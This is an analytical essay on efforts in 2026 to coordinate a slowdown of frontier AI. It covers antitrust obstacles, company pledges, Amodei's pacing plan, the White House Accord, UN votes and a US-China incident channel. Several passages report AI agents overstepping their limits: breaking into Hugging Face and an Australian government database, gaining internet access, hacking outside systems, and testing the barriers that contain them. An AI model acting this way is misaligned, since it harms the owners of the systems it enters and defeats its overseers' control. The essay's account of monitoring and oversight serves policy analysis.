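American companies can't simply sign a contract to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. Executives can go to prison, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a developer couldn't sue a rival that broke the deal, which would otherwise be the most obvious penalty for racing.

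A safety motive does not automatically protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price, which the society argued would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court would not accept a defence that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided to protect competition. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make a fairly similar argument.

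Joint work on safety tests or security standards carries much less risk. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about the harder case, in which competitors agree that safety requires slowing the rollout of new capabilities. The question was whether existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation or whether such an agreement needs special protection.

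The industry has been divided over how much legal obstacles to coordination matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could both be right, since a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission, but it can't agree with rivals on how fast they will all go without legal risk.

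AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), critics outside the administration, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

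Even talking about a slowdown in public may be legally risky. In September 2026, days after several chief executives endorsed the idea, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of coordinating to slow AI development. The plaintiffs argue that such coordination could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Competitors may lawfully reach the same decision independently, so the case will probably depend on whether the executives did more than support one another's statements.

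The US government could solve the antitrust problem. Under the Defense Production Act, it can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. Congress could also impose the limit by statute. Companies don't make an agreement with one another by obeying the same statute, and they can legally lobby for it together.

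### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading American companies would not cover Chinese developers. Suppose an outsider is six months behind and the leaders cut their pace by half. After twelve months, the leaders have made six months of progress and the outsider has made twelve, so the outsider has caught up. A three-month lead would last six months. These estimates are probably too short, because followers learn from the leaders' models and publications and would also slow down somewhat.

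An outsider that catches up reduces what A and B gain by slowing together. If that gain falls from 3 to 2, the expected penalty for racing must exceed 2 instead of 1. If it falls below 1, A and B would rather both race, and no amount of inspecting each other will help.

Developers of open-weight models also make coordination harder because, even if they stop releasing new models, they can't stop other people from improving the ones already published. They also give customers an alternative to companies that slow down. At first, though, a limit could exclude most of these developers because they are behind the frontier.

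Amodei would keep export controls on chips to preserve the American lead while the leading companies slow down. He thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This argument is persuasive for a modest slowdown, but a deep or long one would use up any realistic lead.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, to share information about risks, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. None limited how quickly a company could build such a model.

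The companies chose their own testers and reported on their own progress. A breach would mainly have damaged their reputations. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so a plainly broken public promise might also have led to a legal case. But the commitments were loose enough that a breach would have been hard to prove.

On July 26, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research and develops common practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This kind of coordination among developers is the least likely to violate antitrust law. But the Forum doesn't limit how fast its members develop AI, and it can't inspect or fine them.

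At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies came closer to accepting a limit. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, so the agreement at least began to address the outsider problem.

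However, each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them and can revise them later. A developer under pressure could therefore change a threshold to avoid breaking its promise. The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Several missed the deadline and faced no formal penalty.

California has since given promises of this kind some legal force. Under a 2025 state law, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That penalty is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The law also leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer, so a company can comply by following weak rules.

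### Altman on licences and an international agency

Altman has supported an international agency fairly consistently, but his view of domestic licensing has changed. In May 2023, a few days before OpenAI published its proposal, he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. In a 2024 interview, he still wanted an international agency to oversee safety testing of the most powerful systems, although he worried about regulatory overreach. That July, in the *Washington Post*, he called for a coalition of democracies led by the United States and described an IAEA-like body as only one possible model.

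By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that a requirement for government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Yet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, one day before Kratsios rejected global governance there, Altman said the world might need something like the IAEA for AI. These statements may be consistent, because a national licence would bind OpenAI but not its foreign rivals, whereas an international agency might bind them all. A less generous reading is that Altman prefers the rules that are furthest from taking effect.

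OpenAI went somewhat further in September 2026. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, promised to work for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", and said OpenAI would work with other developers with or without government support. Altman added that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026), but neither he nor Lehane gave a number.

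### What 1,171 employees asked for

The calls of 2026 began with the companies' staff. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), though Platformer counted nearly 1,400. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. They also said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

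The signatories asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask for a slowdown. Anthropic's Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

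The appeal is good evidence that many insiders see themselves in something like the first version of the game. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The appeal can't change those incentives, since its signatories didn't promise to do anything.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in mid-September, shortly after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger to humanity. He wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI models were helping to build their successors. He also feared that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

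Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine" for such research. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

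1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify them.

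Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those regulators can fine a bank or take away its licence, while Anthropic's evaluators can only report what they find. In the model, they raise p, but F stays close to zero unless customers, investors or a court respond.

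The pace limit comes in the second and third steps, which Anthropic can't take alone. Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He likened it to Cold War caps on missiles that left each side with its deterrent. The speed limit is close to the growth limit that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023, but Amodei relies on agreements between governments instead of an authority above them.

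### Who agreed, and who didn't

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the plan within days. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Hassabis thought "the direction is correct" but that parts of the proposal needed reassessment. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also favoured independent evaluators, but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI and that its benefits should spread faster.

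Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement. His opposition was a serious problem for any voluntary agreement, because Meta is rich enough to take advantage if other developers slow down.

Others objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that an unregulated race was likely to end badly, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead, as the Baruch Plan would have done. Altman and Musk had fallen behind and also supported Amodei, which counts a little against this suspicion, although their support had not yet required them to give anything up.

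Trump replied on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins. In terms of the model, Trump was putting a very high value on racing alone. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* also quotes him as writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

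Trump then called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Each side apparently suspected that the proposal would help the other, as one would expect if the two governments trust each other too little to slow down together. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed a halt.

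A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. But White also reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party, partly because of cyberattacks.

Amodei's second step depended on the American government, which rejected it almost immediately. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks significant safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident.

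### Companies that slowed down alone

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a trained model practises tasks, as Axios reported. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers around them.

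These pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most advanced work for days or weeks and survive. But OpenAI was dealing with problems in its own systems and decided for itself when to resume. It did not promise to pause again if a competitor paused.

Anthropic slowed down more deliberately. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would delay the start of initial training for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters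 against misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security.

Anthropic's other new rule requires it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. This is a small restriction at present. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, two weeks without any AI would set Anthropic back by about a week. Anthropic can still use its older models during the wait, so the delay should be shorter than that unless the new model is a very large advance.

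The rule would matter more if models could build their successors in days. A 14-day wait would then allow at most 26 generations a year, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would allow four to six. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

Investors did not obviously punish the decision. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their November offering price the week before, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and whether a rival gained customers during the delay would be a stronger test.

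Anthropic can also easily reverse such steps. Shortly before Amodei published his first essay, the company decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Evaluators have regular access now because Anthropic allows it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore asks Congress to make the main measures compulsory for all developers: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of the frontier.

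### The White House Accord

The administration chose a gentler form of coordination. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The government uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Greg Brockman, who had co-written OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority, signed for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon had made the 2023 commitments but were not among the six.

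The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider would assess it. An independent board committee would oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Several layers of oversight make sense because a company can ignore its own staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee and an outside auditor would make it harder to dismiss such warnings quietly. But each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason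 not to offend it.

At first the accord had no dates. The companies settled some with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
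| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance |

The companies have no deadline for completing the audits, and they promise only to try to meet one for the board meeting. The timetable does not limit compute, capability or the number of new models, so a company could meet every deadline while training as fast as it can.

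Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks seemed to regard the matter as settled and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

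The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Ferguson, the FTC chair who had doubted their motives for seeking an exemption, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. His presence may reassure the signatories' lawyers about narrow technical work, but a president's signature doesn't exempt an agreement on the pace of AI development from antitrust law.

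The accord fits the American position on international bodies quite well, since the companies coordinate under the US government's supervision and no foreign government has a say. It also shows that the US government will sponsor coordination among developers as long as no developer has to slow down.

### Has any agreed slowdown taken effect?

By early December 2026, no two frontier developers had publicly agreed to a limit on training, capability or releases. The September lawsuit alleges that four of them agreed to such a limit, but the public evidence shows only that developers held some of the same opinions and made their decisions separately.

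| Commitment | Does it limit pace? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | The companies and testers they choose | Reputation, and possibly an FTC case for deception |
| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | No | Its members | Standing among the other members |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Only if a company decides that it has crossed its own risk threshold | Mainly the company | Reputation, plus up to $1 million per violation where California law applies |
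| *Pacing the Frontier* statement, July 2026 | No, it asks for the means to do so | Nobody | Nothing, since the signatories made no promise |
| OpenAI's pauses, August to October 2026 | Yes, for about two weeks each | OpenAI | Nothing, since both have ended |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, since autumn 2026 | No | METR and any other evaluators Anthropic admits | Bad publicity if the evaluators report it |
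| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November 2026 | Yes, for Anthropic alone | Anthropic, with its evaluators in a position to notice | Reputation, and possibly claims from investors it misled |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Internal teams, hired auditors and board committees | Reputation and the president's displeasure |

Because Anthropic is now a listed company, knowingly false statements about its safety practices could lead to a securities lawsuit. That may be the strongest penalty in the table, but it would punish Anthropic for misleading investors, not for speeding up again.

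The individual delays don't show that the whole frontier has slowed. Constantin reports that one day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind attributed the recent jump in its Gemini models to AI helping to improve itself. If Google keeps that pace while Anthropic waits, the frontier may advance almost as quickly as before, with a less cautious company in the lead.

The developers have coordinated on information, testing and internal controls without an international authority, but not on the pace of development. They might not need an international authority to slow down within the United States. A federal limit on pace, enforced with inspections and large fines, would remove the antitrust problem and add the penalties that American companies' promises lack. It would not bind developers in China, where the government would have to impose its own limit.

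## What do other governments want, and what have they agreed?

American export controls can make chips scarcer for Chinese developers, but American law can't regulate those developers directly, so a limit that covers both countries needs the Chinese government's consent. Many other governments want a say too. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier. China and Russia favour a central role for the UN, Britain is seeking shared principles, and many poorer countries care at least as much about access to the technology as about its dangers. Only the members of the European Union have clearly put their own AI developers under an authority above the national government, and they share that authority with close neighbours.

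### China

China was already arguing for a central UN role before Washington turned against one. In 2024 it proposed a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States supported it. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI* quotes China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, calling the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". Fu said China had acted because the gap between developed and developing countries was widening. He also asked Washington to drop its proposed restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, which he thought could divide the world's standards and rules. These two arguments support each other, because American controls on chips and investment would be harder to defend if governments came to accept that every country is entitled to advanced AI.

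Beijing has since made open-source technology part of its appeal. In October 2026 it released the Xiong'an Vision, which calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). Such cooperation suits Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and buyers who worry that Washington could cut them off. It would also make any later limit harder to enforce, since published models stay in circulation.

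China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and China launched it a year later. Beijing presents it as a way to share technology and coordinate national rules. Founding it is a little at odds with Fu's argument that the UN is the most representative forum, although a country can belong to both.

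China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before they offer a generative AI service to the public. But it does not appear to have offered foreign inspectors any access to DeepSeek or Alibaba. China can endorse UN leadership without offering that access, and with very little burden on its companies, because neither the Panel nor the Global Dialogue inspects anyone and China could veto an inspectorate in the Security Council.

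### The European Union and Britain

The EU's members have given up more authority over their AI developers. Under the AI Act, officials in Brussels can evaluate a model from Mistral, the leading French developer, and fine the company even if the French government objects. Washington rejects similar outside control, which European governments probably found easier to accept because they also share a parliament and a court.

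EU members give up less than it might seem by accepting the European Commission's supervision of AI developers. Most of the strongest models that Europeans use come from American or Chinese companies, so the Commission mainly supervises other countries' developers. Its power also depends on access to the European market, so the rules would do little about a system like the unreleased OpenAI model that ran most of the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face. The EU does not appear to have offered to accept inspectors from Washington or Beijing, which would be very different from accepting them from Brussels.

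France has also tried to involve the Security Council, using its presidency of the Council in September 2026 to call the meeting on frontier AI. France argued that AI gives more people the expertise needed for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. It had a legal reason to stress weapons, because the Council deals with threats to international peace and has no general authority over the safety of commercial products.

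Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute tests only the models that developers agree to submit, which is why Anthropic was able to withhold one in 2026. Britain is one of the few countries outside the United States and China that could open a frontier developer to international inspection, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind's owner is American, and the US government might object to foreign inspectors.

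### Countries that mainly buy AI

Most governments have had little part in writing rules for AI. According to Mills, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the global South, were not represented in any of seven major governance initiatives. China gains support by offering those countries a forum where every state has a vote.

They also want the technology itself. In a September 2025 address to the Security Council, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to invest in training, public infrastructure and more diverse data, and to give all countries fair access to AI tools and computing power, according to the UN transcript. But the financing options he had prepared were voluntary. Without guaranteed UN money, a government that wants a data centre will probably listen to whichever power offers to finance one.

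South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned the same meeting that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the iron curtain. Countries on the wrong side would have to live with AI's effects without being able to build or shape it.

Access and safety conflict when a government wants its own copy of a powerful model, because the developer could not correct that copy or shut it down. Developers could instead offer access through a cloud service that they monitor. That would be safer in some respects, but the government would still depend on a foreign company.

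Few of these countries have a frontier developer to inspect. But some host large data centres for foreign companies, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be much weaker if developers could avoid it by training their models in a third country. Inspectors would need permission from the host governments, which gives those governments bargaining power. Promising computing power in return for inspections would resemble the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the countries that most need computing power are often not the ones with large data centres.

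### Russia's draft resolution

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The committee deals with economic and development questions, and every UN member has a seat on it. The UN press release used as the source for EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) listed 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets reported 42. Abstentions don't count towards the majority, so the draft passed with votes from only about two in five UN members. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

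Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft UN resolution on AI, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The draft excludes military AI and has 13 points, including one that human rights must be respected throughout an AI system's life. The fullest account, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, reports that Russia wanted member states to take stock of the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and confirm their support for both. Russia also wanted them to affirm the UN's "central coordinating role" in the global discussion of AI, and to endorse technology transfer, linguistic diversity and digital sovereignty.

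These aims suit Russia, which has no developer near the frontier and would like fewer decisions to depend on American companies. Leaving out military AI also suits Russia because it is at war. The published accounts mention no offer to open Russian laboratories to outsiders, and no rules on frontier model testing, compute limits or inspections.

The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It may have meant open-source AI, since Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, acknowledged complaints that earlier versions gave open-source technology too much attention. The Trump administration supports open-weight models, so it probably objected to the UN favouring any one technology, rather than to open-source AI.

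The European objections were different. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed its substance. That process is probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. The Europeans were therefore defending a UN timetable, whereas American officials want to keep the UN out of AI governance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote proved there was no consensus.

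Chumakov dismissed these procedural objections as pretexts. In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he argues that Western countries wanted to delay decisions, above all on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. He may be partly right, because governments often object to procedure when they dislike the substance. But the procedural worry wasn't only a Western excuse, since Mexico voted for the draft and still asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue.

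Developing countries were divided too. Cuba wanted these countries to have a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. Paraguay voted no. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

### Why the vote doesn't measure support for AI safety

A government's vote on Russia's draft doesn't show whether that government makes AI developers safer or regulates them at home. North Korea co-sponsored the draft, and the EU, which has some of the strictest AI law in the world, objected to it.

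The same governments voted very differently on other AI questions. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, so no EU member did. If the November vote had been about whether the UN should study AI, far fewer governments would have sided with the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that Guterres called the appointment decision "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding" of AI.

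In 2025 the United States and Russia also voted together, opposing a UN resolution on military AI along with Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Russia defended the UN's authority over civilian AI, where it has little to lose, but opposed even a mild resolution on military AI.

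Some votes had more to do with Russia than with AI. Ukraine had abstained from the vote on the Panel because one of the 40 panel members was a Russian specialist in AI regulation, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. A year before the Russian draft, the same committee had passed a resolution on information technology and development by 174 votes to 2, with Argentina and the United States against, according to a United Nations (2025) voting record. Many governments that readily support UN work on technology evidently would not support the Russian draft.

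An American vote against a resolution in the Second Committee is also weak evidence of American views on AI. At the same November session, the United States voted against a resolution on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings held in Tehran.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important agreement of 2026 was for an AI hotline between the United States and China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for one at trade talks in September, and both countries announced it on 25 and 26 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, had described the talks on AI as candid and constructive.

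The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official versions, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), so the two governments apparently differ on what they agreed to call the subject.

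China and the United States also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability between the two countries more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy could make it.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Exchanging test methods is compatible with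 that reluctance because it doesn't require either country to delay or change a model.

The channel could be most useful when an AI agent acts without its developer's permission. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington, with details of the agents and how to block them, could prevent that if Chinese officials believed it. But they might reasonably suspect that the American government was behind the hacking and had made up the story about runaway software.

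The incidents of 2026 show some of the limits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, and one got into an Australian government database. Washington probably wouldn't have had to tell Beijing about either, because the two governments have not publicly defined a serious incident or said what notice they owe each other. Nor have they said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government also can't report what a developer hasn't told it. An early warning may embarrass the company, expose a weakness that others could exploit, and give a rival a reason to demand restrictions, so both sides have reasons to stay quiet.

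Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a summit of Pacific Rim leaders on 18 and 19 November. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the AI talks as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the two sides held the talks that month or settled any of these questions. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida.

### Paris, Manchester and the Secretary-General

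Other governments have tried to bring in more countries. On 9 November 2026, six of them, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

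The Paris Call shows that American developers can join an international arrangement that their own government has not signed. But Google, Meta and China also stayed out. A participating company that delayed a model after worrying test results would give Google and Meta, two of its richest competitors, a chance to catch up.

Britain hopes to reach the governments that Paris did not. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States, China, Russia, the EU and several large developing countries.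 But it works by consensus and has no inspectors. When the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the other leaders issued a declaration anyway, but it did not commit Washington.

The independent checks are the most ambitious part of Burnham's plan. They would add a great deal to the White House Accord if a foreign inspector did them, but little if the developer hired the auditor. Britain has not announced that it wants foreign inspectors. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain is therefore asking others to accept checks that it doesn't yet require by law at home. Passing such a law first would make the request more credible, but it might also encourage developers to move work elsewhere.

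Guterres made the most ambitious request and set the shortest deadline. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two months earlier he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. But governments needed about a year just to set up the Panel and the Dialogue, which have no powers, and the Secretary-General can't make any government negotiate. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pressing for the framework.

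| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Who checks? | What happens after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Two governments | Hold talks and keep a channel open for incidents | Nobody | No announced penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies | Share serious alerts; allow outside testing "where appropriate" | Outside testers, in cases that remain undefined | No announced penalty |
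| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Possibly human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Undecided | Undecided |
| Guterres's framework, proposed for late 2027 | All UN members, if they agree | Undecided | Some form of independent oversight | Undecided |

None of these arrangements guarantees a warning to a hospital in Kenya if an American AI agent breaks into its records. The channel with Beijing would not cover Kenya. OpenAI or Anthropic might send an alert under the Paris Call, but Google and Meta have made no such promise under it, and an alert shared among the signatories would not necessarily reach Kenya. Kenya is represented in the G20 only through the African Union. Extending the duty to warn to any country whose systems an agent has entered would be a fairly easy improvement, and it would not require anyone to inspect a developer.

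A limit on the pace of development would need much more than the two existing arrangements and the two proposals, none of which yet includes a ceiling on compute or capability. The United States and China have a private channel but no inspectors, while the countries most interested in independent checks control few of the leading developers. A British or UN framework could supply common rules and trusted staff, but Washington and Beijing would still have to let those staff into American and Chinese data centres.
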